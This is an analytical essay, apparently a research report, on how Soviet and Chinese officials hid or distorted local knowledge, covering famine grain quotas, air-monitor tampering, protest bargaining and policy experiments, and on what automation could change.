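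Each industrial ministry built its own computer system, and Gerovitch describes these systems as incompatible with one another. The ministries ran their industries like separate fiefdoms and did not want to share information or decisions. Meanwhile, the Defence Ministry was building its own network. When economists asked it to open the network to civilian use, it replied that it already got all the money it wanted while they got none, and that if they cooperated neither would get any. The country could evidently build networks for an important enough customer, so weak hardware does not explain why the available computers could not exchange data.

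Peters considers this rivalry the main cause. MIT Press, the book's publisher, describes his thesis as a reversal of roles, in which the American network grew out of state funding and collaborative research while its Soviet counterparts failed because of unregulated competition among self-interested institutions.

Even if every ministry had cooperated and owned a modern computer, the a_ij figures would still have come from the factories. Suppose a tractor takes four tonnes of steel and the director reports five. For a plan of 1,000 tractors, the computer allocates 5,000 tonnes, and the director hides the extra 1,000 in case next month's delivery fails. Another factory then goes short of steel, even though the calculation was correct.

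Planners tended to raise the target for anyone who beat it, so it was safer for directors to hide capacity as well as materials. The CIA study lists the threat to managers' control over information as one reason they had little interest in installing the systems. It predicted more resistance to newer designs that linked production directly to management, since these left little room for "error or obfuscation".

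Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion in the mid-1980s, and blames computerisation. That rise is hard to attribute to computers, because so few enterprises had a computerised management system. More usefully, Gerovitch observes that lower-level officials sent up rosy reports, while people exchanged accurate information only locally, "like black-market goods". Such distortion also occurred without computers, as in the inflated harvest reports before China's Great Leap famine.

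### The fixers

People called tolkachi, or "pushers", held much of the accurate information. Factories sent these supply agents out to obtain what the plan had promised but not delivered. If the ball bearings had not arrived, a tolkach travelled to the bearing plant with something to offer, perhaps spare timber, a favour owed from last year, or a few bottles of cognac. Much of this was against the rules, but ministries and Party secretaries mostly put up with it because they too had to meet targets, and a factory without bearings could not meet its own.

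*How Not to Network* (Peters 2016) repeats a Finnish joke that in Finland everything works and nothing can be arranged, while in Russia nothing works but everything can be arranged. East German factories also had people who arranged things informally. Scott thanks the anthropologist Birgit Müller for research on these "fixers and traders," which helped to show how planned order and informal arrangements depended on each other.

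No management system recorded these deals, and better software would not have changed that. Recording the cognac would have created evidence of an offence. Reporting the spare timber honestly would have prompted the ministry to take it, and the factory would have lost its means of getting bearings. Much of the rest of each deal was trust between two people who had dealt with each other for years.

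Soviet factory directors and their fixers provide some of the best evidence that officials' rule-breaking can serve a ruler. They worked for the state and used local knowledge on the spot instead of reporting it, and without them output would have fallen in factories that the leadership cared about. But fixers spent much of their time relieving shortages that other factories' hoarding had made worse. The Soviet Union also never tried to do without them, so nobody knows how a plan with honest figures and no fixers would have performed.

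### What faster machines changed

Later hardware solved the arithmetic problem. Ordinary servers can now solve systems of equations with millions of unknowns if most of the coefficients are zero, and data crosses a country in a fraction of a second. This is one reason some people think AI could make central planning workable. Hardware has also partly solved the problem of false figures, because weighbridges, smart meters and satellites can measure quantities that planners once had to ask directors for.

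Machine learning has weakened Hayek's objection to statistics too. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare machine learning with the paperwork of Scott's planners. The old bureaucracies sorted people into a few crude categories, while learning systems can use thousands of narrow ones and revise them as behaviour changes. These systems can also pick up some tacit information that no form would have recorded, although they sometimes get it badly wrong.

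They also change how people can contest their classification. People whom officials had misclassified could often see the category they had been put in, and could argue or evade. When American lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, anyone could see it on a map. A credit score that draws on a phone's average battery level is much harder to contest. Farrell and Fourcade describe systems that correct themselves by tracking how people react, without anyone having to complain, but the systems' owners choose the goal of those corrections.

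Most of the examples are American companies, and Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, notes that the idea seems designed for advanced, more or less liberal economies. Open complaint was never very safe in an autocracy, so a ruler has less of it to lose, but evasion can still provide information. Officials in the Tanzanian capital could learn something about villagisation from smuggling if they asked why it was happening. A government that could prevent the smuggling would lose that information.

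Faster machines have done less to reduce the rivalry between ministries. Software can now translate between incompatible systems, but it cannot make an agency hand over data that gives the agency power. That takes a leader willing to compel the agency, and in 1970 the two most powerful men in the country stayed away from the meeting. A computer also cannot correct a director who reports five tonnes of steel instead of four, unless someone who does not answer to that director weighs the steel.

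## Did human officials ever deliver local knowledge to the centre?

Soviet factory directors hid steel to protect themselves against the next plan. Chinese officials had similar reasons to misreport harvests during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China within a few years, and the results were far worse. The famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them villagers.

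### The grain quota

Many local officials exaggerated their harvests. In the familiar account, they did so to win praise, and the centre believed them and calculated its usual share of the grain from the inflated figures. This account suited the centre, which blamed local leaders for the disaster afterwards.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that exaggerated production reports leave much of the famine unexplained. After the state had taken its grain in 1959, the countryside still had about 2,329 calories a day for each person, nearly three times the 804 needed to prevent mass deaths, so some places must have had far less than others. Provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. Exaggerated reports probably do not explain this, because the pattern also appears when production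 is estimated from weather, soil and population.

Meng and colleagues blame the way the state collected grain. The centre set each region's quota in advance and did not lower it if the harvest failed. The quota was the expected harvest minus the ration the centre meant to leave the villagers, so every tonne by which the harvest fell short came out of their food.

The centre had practical reasons for such a rigid rule. Roads and telephone lines were poor, and a purge in 1957 had removed many statisticians. Checking a harvest often took more than a year, so in practice quotas depended on harvests from two or more years earlier.

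The centre also could not trust local leaders, who knew the size of the harvest but lied about it. Some under-reported to keep grain for their villagers or themselves, and others over-reported to win promotion. Meng and colleagues argue that a fixed quota gave officials less to gain from lying.

Their example has two farming regions, A and B, and a city that grows nothing. Each of the three needs 100 tonnes of grain to survive. In four years out of five, A grows 250 tonnes and B grows 170. In the fifth year both harvests fall by 20%, to 200 and 136. The centre plans for the average total of 403 tonnes and wants each place to have an equal share, about 134. The last row below, added to their example, shows the result if the centre had shared out the actual harvest.

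| Tonnes, rounded | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | Gives 106 | Gives 29 | Receives 134 |
| Food in a good year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year with an adjusted quota | 112 | 112 | 112 |

Region A goes hungry although it has the better land, because it loses more tonnes than B when the harvest falls by 20%. The country still has enough food for everyone. But to adjust the quota, the centre would have had to learn the size of the harvest within weeks, and it would have relied on officials who could claim a bad harvest every year.

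Exaggeration makes matters worse. Suppose A's officials had overstated past harvests by 30 tonnes and the centre had believed them. It would have expected 270 tonnes from A and set the quota at 126, leaving A with 74 tonnes in a bad year.

Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas explain 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. The estimate depends on assumptions about how the centre forecast harvests, and it leaves most of the deaths to be explained by other causes, including the zeal of provincial leaders.

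Honest warnings did not help much either. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a leadership meeting in Lushan. Mao and his followers did not want to believe reports of poor harvests, and Mao dismissed Peng soon afterwards. The state's share of that year's harvest was about 28% higher than in 1958. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died.

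### Growth figures

After Mao, local leaders had more reason to exaggerate economic growth than harvests. To test whether provinces exaggerated growth, Wallace compared reported growth with electricity use, a less politically sensitive figure. Between 2000 and 2009, reported growth minus growth in electricity use was about one percentage point higher in years when a province changed its governor or Party secretary. The difference remained after accounting for the economic share of services, which use less electricity than industry. A real burst of economic activity around a change of leader could still explain some of it.

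Similarly, research described in Good Authority's *Here's why it matters* found that very few provinces reported growth below their target, while many reported growth just above it.

Carnegie Endowment (2014) gives exaggeration a smaller role. Provinces' growth rates add up to more than the national rate partly because two provinces can count the same activity and provinces use different methods. The centre then reconciles the figures with its own surveys.

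Some leaders also distrusted the official figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who was running the province of Liaoning and later became premier, told American diplomats that growth figures were "man-made". He preferred electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. He trusted the freight figures because the railway charged by weight and so had a reason to weigh the goods. He could learn from these measures how much activity there was, but little about why a particular county was struggling.

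### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) draws on direct evidence of what officials knew, which studies of false statistics have to infer. It uses emails leaked in December 2014 from the Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south-central China. One of the department's jobs was to collect angry online posts and report on them to the province. It sent some of its reports up and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare the two.

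| Complaints, January–November 2014 | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing the prefecture government of wrongdoing | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Accusing counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Accusing other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county had ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top leaders had been born or worked there. Similar accusations of violence and embezzlement reached the province from one county but not from another.

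Complaints that affected many people were also much less likely to reach higher levels of government than those that affected a single person or household. This is bad for early warning, because widely shared grievances are more likely to end in protest. However, only about 5% of the complaints concerned individuals, so the comparison relies on a small group.

The department had little reason to be frank, because the prefecture's leaders, not the province, decided whether its head would be promoted. Leaving things out was also safer than inventing them, because a department that reported regularly had formally done its duty. Most of the posts stayed online, on sites the prefecture could not censor, but provincial governments still relied mainly on reports from the level below.

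The emails come from one prefecture, and its officials may have told the province more by telephone or in person. Pan and Chen think the case is fairly typical, since the prefecture was neither unusually rich nor unusually corrupt, and its leaders' career incentives were common elsewhere. The officials did send up half the accusations against counties they had no ties to, so they seem to have been reasonably willing to pass on bad news about other people.

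### A reporting system that nobody used

Local leaders' reluctance to share bad news delayed China's national response to the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. In 2004 the government tried to solve this problem for infectious diseases by introducing a system through which hospitals could report cases online to the national Center for Disease Control (CDC). NZ Herald describes officials in Beijing following hospitals' reports on screens. According to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, the system cost 730 million yuan and had worked for avian flu and plague.

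In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia. Their hospitals deferred to local health officials and did not enter the cases in the disease-reporting system. The South China Morning Post describes a leaked document from Wuhan Central Hospital, where doctors needed their supervisors' approval to report cases. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy director of China's CDC, was surprised to learn that nobody had used the system all month.

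City and provincial investigators also had useful information. On 30 December they concluded that there were no clusters of cases, yet noted a family in which several people had fallen ill. Good Authority argues that if national experts had seen this, they would probably have realised sooner that the virus was spreading between people. Another three weeks passed before a new team of national experts established that it was highly contagious, and Huang dates the government's decisive measures to after 20 January. Beijing first heard of the outbreak because somebody had posted the city's internal notices online.

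This case offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Local officials failed to pass on an important warning to the centre. The software meant to bypass them also failed to deliver it, because officials no longer handled the data but still controlled the people who entered it. The doctors were indispensable because no instrument was testing for a disease that nobody had yet identified.

### Air monitors

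Instruments work better than officials when the centre knows in advance what it wants to measure. In China, local officials' careers depended partly on reducing air pollution, and until 2012 or later their own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the centre. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time. If readings from two neighbouring stations conflicted, the system raised an alert.

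*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from 654 air-monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after the day each city's stations joined the network. The air itself was unlikely to change suddenly on that day. The study used PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the stations still measured it with the same equipment and method, and only the reporting had changed.

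Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, 35% of the average level after automation. The old figures had therefore understated pollution by roughly a third. Satellite measurements showed no jump at the same time, and the higher readings lasted. Cities could choose to automate before their deadline, perhaps in a season when the air was cleaner, so Greenstone and colleagues also examined cities that had waited until the deadline.

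In 33 of the 74 cities with separate estimates, the jump in reported pollution after automation was statistically significant, and in 12 it exceeded 75 micrograms. Officials in poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) also describes the manipulation as widespread. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, which suggests that residents had been misled too, although the government was also publicising the problem at the time.

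Automated air monitoring is the best evidence that machines can report local conditions to the centre better than officials do. Air readings reached Beijing without needing approval from anyone in a city's environmental bureau, whereas hospital staff could keep a case out of the disease reporting system by not entering it.

Local officials still manipulated the readings. They sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the centre took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It gave each firm cities in several provinces, partly so that none would grow too close to local officials.

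Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other government contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After a contract, the firm's stations reported cleaner air, but satellite readings showed no change. By a rough calculation, the contracts cancelled 65% to 130% of any improvement the reform had brought in those cities. Environmental enforcement near the monitors also fell.

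The principal-agent problem persisted here after automation because people still had to look after the machines, but cheating became harder to do and easier to detect. Before automation, an official could lower a reading by typing a different number. Afterwards, a city had to tamper with equipment or win over a contractor, and the centre could partly check the readings by satellite.

### Going around the responsible official

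Autocrats have also had useful human sources. Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), a study of communist Europe and China, that single-party states built confidential channels for sending information upward and found ways to correct for distortion. In China, journalists at the state news agency write internal bulletins for leaders about matters they may not publish. Citizens' petitions and letters have exposed misconduct by cadres. Pan and Chen mention surprise visits by central authorities to lower-level governments.

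An investigation tour helped end the worst policies of the Great Leap. In the spring of 1961 Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, spent about six weeks in villages in Hunan, including his birthplace. He concluded that the communal dining halls where villagers had to eat should close. The centre soon let families cook for themselves again, though by then millions had died.

Like Li's freight figures, these channels carry reports from people with little reason to protect the official concerned. A petitioner who has lost land has no stake in the county leader's promotion. But local governments can gain control of these channels too. Prefecture offices that receive petitions answer mainly to the prefecture, so a petition against its leaders may go no further than an email would. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, find that informal channels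 within the Chinese state can substitute for formal ones, so a leader may learn through personal connections what official reports omit.

Good information does not guarantee a regime's survival either. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had many of these channels and still fell in 1989.

A complaint can help the ruler even if it never reaches the top. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third answered an ordinary request, and more answered when the writer threatened to complain to higher levels or to organise collective action. Such threats give the county a reason to solve the problem before its superiors hear of it. Software might be able to create the same threat, which is part of the appeal of complaint hotlines.

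### Why local officials collude

Officials sometimes keep things from the centre in order to carry out its orders. *How Authoritarian Rule Works* (O'Brien, 2009) discusses the sociologist Xueguang Zhou's research on collusion between local officials and their immediate superiors. The centre issues more orders than anyone could carry out, attaches heavy rewards and penalties to them, and sends inspectors to check. A county that will share the blame for a township's missed target therefore has reason to help the township get through the inspection.

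Much of this collusion breaks the rules. Officials move money from one budget line to another, give presents at holidays, and buy off people who could block a project. Zhou describes some of it as organisational failure, but O'Brien thinks the system depends on it. On this reading, central leaders know that local officials will carry out only part of what they order, and they use periodic campaigns to limit collusion without trying to eliminate it.

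O'Brien's argument is an interpretation that cannot be tested against a China without collusion. It also does not explain how a ruler could keep the useful kind of collusion. Zhou distinguishes flexibility that helps get a job done from flexibility that serves special interests, but O'Brien accepts that the two are nearly impossible to separate in practice. Still, if O'Brien is even partly right, officials have served the centre by using local knowledge that they did not report. Reporting that the road money had paid for a school roof would have invited punishment.

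Officials were much worse at giving the centre early warning than at using their knowledge on the spot. They passed bad news upward mainly when it concerned somebody else, and an autocrat may lose little by replacing their reports with instruments where instruments can measure what matters. Their local use of knowledge is harder to replace, and it often depended on the same dishonesty in their reports.

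In the grain example, if region A's officials had understated past harvests by 15 tonnes, the quota would have been 96 tonnes and the region would have kept 104 in the bad year. Region B would have had 102 and the city 129, so everybody would have survived. Before the famine, the centre treated under-reporting as a serious abuse and campaigned against it. Accurate measurement would have ended under-reporting as well as exaggeration. The villagers would then have depended on the centre to lower the quota when it saw the true harvest, and in 1959 the centre was unwilling to believe that the harvest had failed.

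## How do Chinese local officials buy social peace?

By the early 2010s, Chinese official statistics recorded an average of about 500 "mass disturbances" a day. Unrest on a smaller scale had brought down governments elsewhere, so the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee (2013), in *Austerity, Polarity and the Prospect of Regime Change*, asked what kept the Chinese government standing. Lee's answer came from four years of ethnographic research, begun in 2008, among the grassroots officials whose job is to keep order and the people who protest to them. Lee and a co-author, Yonghong Zhang, use the term "bargained authoritarianism" for what they found. The Party allows no organised opposition, but ordinary people can haggle with its local officials over money and favours. Three methods do most of the work:

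- In protest bargaining, officials give people cash or other benefits to go home. The Chinese phrase is "paying cash for peace", and even the lowest governments receive "stability maintenance funds" for it.
- In legal-bureaucratic absorption, officials steer a grievance into petitions, mediation, arbitration or the courts, where the waiting and paperwork use up people's time, energy and solidarity.
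- In patron-clientelism, officials do favours for pensioners, Party members and former protest leaders, who in return report brewing discontent and calm their neighbours. The favours can be as small as hiking outfits or dance costumes.

Absorption, which draws protesters into slow official procedures, needs the least local knowledge because delay wears everyone down in much the same way. Paying protesters and cultivating clients require officials to know the people they are dealing with.

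### The tents at Huashui

*Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2012) describes "relational repression", in which local officials send protesters' relatives, friends and former neighbours to talk them into giving up. It reconstructs one dispute from 122 interviews, officials' work diaries and a county's internal daily reports. Local governments have had more reason to use this tactic since 2008, when national rules began threatening officials with punishment for using illegal force against crowds.

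By March 2005, villagers in Huashui, a town in Zhejiang province, had been complaining for four years that a chemical park was damaging their crops and health, and had petitioned in Beijing twice. On 24 March they pitched a tent at the park entrance to block deliveries. Officials and police pulled it down, and the villagers put up another. After this had happened several times, the county formed a work team to persuade them to leave.

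The team first had to find out who the activists were and who could influence them. It drew up lists of people in the tents and of their relatives on the public payroll, such as a schoolteacher whose mother was active in the camp and a reservoir official married to the daughter of a protester's uncle. The search went on for weeks because useful ties were hard to find and the activists came and went.

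Then the team tried to split the group by working on people one at a time. In the worst-affected village, it made 48 members responsible for 50 activists, with one member per activist. This sometimes worked quickly. A snack seller who lived five kilometres from the park had suffered little from the pollution, so he had little to give up, and he stopped going to the camp after a single chat with his older brother, a retired cadre.

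Team members also listened to complaints and explained the county's plans, reportedly holding 135 meetings and making more than 4,000 home visits in ten days. Natives of Huashui had an advantage. One said he could walk into the camp without being beaten up, and another said colleagues besieged by villagers would call after midnight for help.

The county also offered money, but people in this fairly prosperous area could afford to refuse it. Some thought no amount of money would make up for the foul air, and others feared what their neighbours would say if they accepted.

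The county mostly made its threats through relatives. Officials who did not try hard enough to remove a family member risked dismissal, expulsion from the Party and prosecution. The county suspended a deputy chief of its investment bureau because his aunt would not leave the tents. Similar pressure worked during a 2004 demolition dispute in Jiahe, a county in Hunan. The authorities there moved a teacher to a remote school because of her mother-in-law's refusal to leave her house. The mother-in-law eventually gave in so that the teacher could get her job back.

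All this largely failed in Huashui. On 10 April the county lost patience and sent in more than 1,500 cadres and police at three in the morning. The fighting injured over 100 of the cadres and police and more than 200 villagers, and the camp then grew to about 30 tents from 22 villages. The protesters let officials remove the tents on 20 May, several days after the county promised to close all thirteen factories.

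Deng and O'Brien conclude that the method works when the state has a strong hold over the go-between and the go-between is close to the protester. The Huashui activists had learned from an earlier round of arrests, so they recruited tent-sitters who had no close relatives working for the state. As a result, many team members had only weak ties to the protesters and little hope of success, and they made only a token effort. Those with strong ties were torn because the polluted air affected their own families too.

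The county's extensive local knowledge was not enough. The officials could find a protester's nephew, but the villagers wanted an end to the pollution, and only the county's leaders could give them that. They had also known about the problem for four years. At best, this kind of knowledge gives the ruler more time, and in this case it gave only a little.

### What the payments cost

Lee quotes a popular jingle, "big disturbance big resolution, small disturbance small resolution, no disturbance no resolution". When people hear that the next village received money for blocking a road, they learn that they can get money the same way.

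Evidence on welfare spending suggests that the jingle is roughly right. In *Buying Inertia*, Pan (2015) found that local governments facing a threat of collective action were more responsive to applicants for *dibao*, China's minimum-income benefit. Youngjoon Lee, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, found that across 31 provinces from 2006 to 2019, more strikes and lawsuits against the government led to more spending on welfare, health, education and housing, but only where internet use was high, apparently because grievances could spread there.

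Whether the money works is less clear. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a later chapter by Pan, describes officials giving *dibao* to people they see as potential troublemakers, which brings regular visits and creates a sense of obligation. The benefit may not reduce these people's protests on average, though it does deter some specific activities.

Buying peace has two other drawbacks for the centre. Grassroots officials gain from instability, because they can cite it when they ask for bigger budgets or a promotion. Lee also found that protesters saw the bargaining as unequal and came away with less respect for the state's authority, even when they accepted the money.

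*Repress or Redistribute?*, a study of China's resource-rich regions, found that local governments there handed out generous social benefits and made mining companies share the expense, rather than spending heavily on police and other means of coercion. Getting companies to contribute requires officials who know which ones can pay and have some hold over them.

### Officials who let protests grow

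Local officials sometimes want people to protest. Ma (2019) argues in *Consent to Contend* that they tolerate crowds whose demands match something they want from their superiors but cannot get by asking. The protest shows those superiors the trouble a refusal might cause.

Deng, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Riding on the power of the masses?*, distinguish two ways officials encourage protest. In "consent instability", the more common, officials leak inside information and tell the police to be unusually tolerant. In "mobilised instability", they deliberately assist the protest. Both main cases concern plans to change a county's status. Counties usually resist becoming urban districts because they lose much of their control over money and land.

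Local officials in Changxing, Zhejiang, used consent instability to win concessions, but in Daye, Hubei, the intermediaries who stirred up the crowd went too far. In August 2005, protesters, about 20,000 by some accounts, stormed the offices of the city government that oversees Daye and blocked an expressway. The officials involved faced serious consequences, and one man was sentenced to two years in prison for posting the call to demonstrate online.

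These cases suggest that officials do sometimes warn the centre, but indirectly. Official channels for changing a superior's mind are weak, so officials let public protests make the objection for them. The objection may well be sound, since the people of Changxing really did dislike the plan. But higher leaders hear only the grievances that suit the officials below them, and they cannot tell how much of the anger is spontaneous. Software would not leak a plan or ask the police to ignore a protest. A ruler who relied on it would no longer face this form of disobedience, but would also hear fewer objections to bad plans before carrying them out.

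### Less money, more arrests

Lee warned in 2013 that a fiscal crisis would make it harder for the government to buy stability. Local governments' income from land sales peaked in 2021, and they have since lost a large part of it.

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counts Chinese protests using news reports, civil society groups and social media. It recorded 948 protests between July and September 2026, more than in the previous quarter but 33% fewer than a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計：Q3爆948起抗議 工人主導、廣東居首* (吳, 2026). Freedom House links the fall to heavier censorship, so the total is a poor guide to whether officials are still managing to calm people down.

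Workers led 44% of the protests, and more than half of the workers' protests were at building sites. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Freedom House links this rise to local governments' dependence on selling land. Counties that are short of money have more reason to seize land, but they can offer residents less.

Wage disputes in November 2026 show what can happen when nobody pays the workers. *（影）中國各地爆欠薪潮 資方嗆「越堵門越不發」 討薪女工反被迫道歉* (曾, 2026) collects cases from a well-known activist account on X. Workers at a food company in Jiangsu, who were owed five months' wages, blocked the gate with their cars. A commenter who appeared to be the boss replied that the more they blocked it, the less he would pay. The owner of an amusement park in Zhejiang told staff they were welcome to go to arbitration or court, but would not get their wages that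 day. Dramatic cases are more likely to be posted, and the posts cannot show how often officials quietly settled disputes that nobody filmed.

*Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record* (Haime, 2026) describes a recent wave of labour arrests and the closure of news outlets and social media accounts that covered workers' grievances. Silencing protesters costs less than paying them, but it removes a source from which Beijing could have learned about unpaid wages.

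At the same time, the central government has pushed for the "legalisation" of petitioning. New regulations took effect in 2022, and a campaign since 2023 has told local governments to send each complaint to the responsible agency and handle it by fixed legal procedures. Taken literally, these instructions leave no room for payments that grow with the size of the crowd. They also make absorption the main method, though the prospect of a court case apparently did not deter the amusement park's owner.

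### Which steps could software take over?

The table breaks the bargaining into steps. The last column is a judgement based on what each step requires.

| Step | What the official has to know | What authority it takes | What software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the leaders and who can reach them | Names, families, jobs, phone numbers | Access to state records | Nearly all of it |
| Split the group | Who has least at stake, who is tired, who dislikes whom | Power to treat people differently | Suggest whom to approach first |
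| Show sympathy | What the family has been through | None, but the visitor needs some standing in the village | Very little |
| Pay | The least each person will accept, and who will hear of it | Money that no schedule covers | Calculate and send the standard sum |
| Threaten | What the person is afraid of losing | Control over police, jobs or benefits | Carry out the threat, once someone has chosen it |
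| Promise | Whether people will believe it | Power to deliver later | Record it and send reminders |

The first step is the easiest to automate. A county police chief quoted by Deng and O'Brien said officers should know protesters' identity, family situation, social relations and contact details. All four fit into a database, and software could match them in minutes, while the Huashui team took weeks.

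A computer could also apply a compensation schedule, which the central government might prefer. If everyone who loses a field receives the same amount per hectare, people gain nothing extra by blocking a road, and officials cannot exaggerate the unrest to get a larger budget. With tracking software, a provincial office could see which disputes had been open for months. The schedule would fail where the payment was too small, as any payment was in Huashui.

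Promises are harder to automate. Suppose that 40 builders, each owed 30,000 yuan by a bankrupt contractor, are blocking a road, and that the town's rules allow an emergency advance of 10,000 yuan each. An official who knows their foreman offers the advance, which costs the town 400,000 yuan. The official also promises that the developer will pay each builder another 10,000 yuan before the New Year holiday, and that the police will take no action over the blocked road. The official can't put these promises in writing, because written promises would show the next group of builders what to ask for and prove that the police had ignored an offence. The foreman may believe them anyway because the official kept a similar promise last year and lives two streets away.

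Officials don't always keep their promises either. County leaders move on, and their successors may have no interest in the arrangement. Workers might well trust an automatic payment on a fixed date more than the word of a Party secretary who is about to be promoted. But an automated system would record the promise, and once other people learned of it, they could all claim the same. Software would therefore make it easier for a government to keep promises it is willing to make to everybody, but wouldn't help with one-off promises it can't afford to repeat.

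Automation could also weaken relational pressure by shrinking the public payroll. *Preventing Protest One Person at a Time* (2017), a later article by the same two scholars, describes the method as labour-intensive. The method depends on people who work for the government or receive benefits from it. Teachers and pensioners would remain, but there would be fewer clerks with relatives in the village. Software could have found the Huashui protester's nephew in the investment bureau within seconds, but if it had already replaced him, the county could not have threatened his job.

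## Does policy experimentation depend on officials who can depart from the rules?

Officials usually want their deals with protesters to stay local, but other departures from the rules have spread from a few villages to the whole of China and become national policy. If rulers get new policies this way, they could lose a source of ideas by replacing local officials with software.

### Experimentation under hierarchy

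Sebastian Heilmann gave this process its usual name, "experimentation under hierarchy", in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (Heilmann, 2008). A local government tries something new, often with the support of a patron higher up. If central leaders notice and like it, ministries choose official trial sites, known as "experimentation points". They then present the most successful sites as models for other places, which officials call going "from point to surface". If the results still look good, the centre turns the policy into national regulations or law.

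Higher-level officials protect local officials who experiment and decide which of their ideas spread. ChinaFile's *What Does Xi Jinping's Top-Down Leadership Mean for Innovation in China?* explains that experimentation appealed to the ruler because failures stayed small and the government could easily reverse them. Heilmann found that experimentation worked well where the political elite could profit from new kinds of private business. It largely failed to provide social goods, which he thought also needed public scrutiny and strict central enforcement.

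### Household farming before anyone allowed it

The best-known example began in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province where collective farming had left people hungry. In late November 1978, according to Sixth Tone, a villager named Yan Hongchang gathered one person from each of the village's 20 families and proposed making each household responsible for its own land and tools. The families would deliver the state's quota and keep some of the rest. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that they expected to go to prison and promised to raise one another's children until the age of 18. The next harvest was 65.5 tonnes, four times the yearly average during the Cultural Revolution. State media have retold the story for decades, so some of its neater details may be embellished.

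The centre had banned household farming. In April 1979 the county Party secretary came to Xiaogang to look into rumours of it but, according to The World of Chinese's *The Xiaogang Experiment*, chose to ignore what was going on. The centre repeated the ban that September, but Anhui's Party secretary, Wan Li, praised the villagers when he visited in 1980. In September 1980 the centre allowed household farming in poor and remote areas and in places where it was already working, and in 1982 it endorsed the practice for the whole country. The county secretary had therefore let it run for about 17 months before any rule allowed it.

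Xiaogang was not the only place to take up household farming. Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, searched 1.8 million entries in local gazetteers, the official chronicles that counties compile. They found that about 10% of counties had begun household farming in 1978, and nearly 70% had done so by 1980. The 1978 figure may be too high, because a keyword search could also pick up counties that recorded a crackdown on the practice.

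Across the 25 economic reforms studied, the counties that pioneered the more bottom-up reforms tended to be far from a railway. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership, also visited them less often before and during the reform. Chen and colleagues conclude that weak oversight gave these counties room to take risks. Automated administration would probably reduce that room, since one of its purposes is to let the central government see what remote counties are doing.

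Scholars disagree about who deserves the credit for household farming. Gaofeng Meng argues that it came out of bargaining between peasants, local officials and the centre, and was neither top-down nor bottom-up. Anhui had already let families farm their own plots in 1961, until Mao stopped it. The officials of 1979 contributed by choosing to leave the ban unenforced long enough to see a harvest.

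### What 633 official trials taught the centre

Most Chinese policy experiments have involved no disobedience. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted 2.25 years. About 54% became national policy, and most of the rest stopped expanding, since the centre rarely cancels a failed trial openly.

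The collection includes only trials that the centre had formally endorsed, so it would leave out the Xiaogang pact. Carbon trading, which it includes, followed a different route:

| Step | Household farming | Carbon trading |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | Villages in 1978, against a central ban | Seven cities and provinces in 2011, with central approval |
| Main choice for local officials | Whether to enforce the ban | How to carry out the trial |
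| Central permission | Partial, in 1980 | Before the trial |
| National policy | 1982, when most counties already had it | 2021 |

China's National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates policy experiments, wants test sites to be representative of the country. In 80.7% of the experiments, the sites were richer than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politics. Ambitious local leaders volunteered for more experiments, and taking part in a successful one was associated with a 22% higher chance of promotion. When a former official of a province became a minister, that ministry gave the province 28.8% more experiments.

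A trial held mostly in richer counties can make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a policy adds 2 percentage points to growth in the richer half of counties and subtracts 2 points in the poorer half, for an average effect of zero. A trial in eight rich counties and two poor ones would show a gain of (8 × 2 − 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2 points. Something similar happened when the centre tested giving counties more control over their finances. Richer counties gained and poorer ones lost, and Wang and Yang projected that a nationwide version would have had no net effect. In this case the centre did not adopt the policy nationally.

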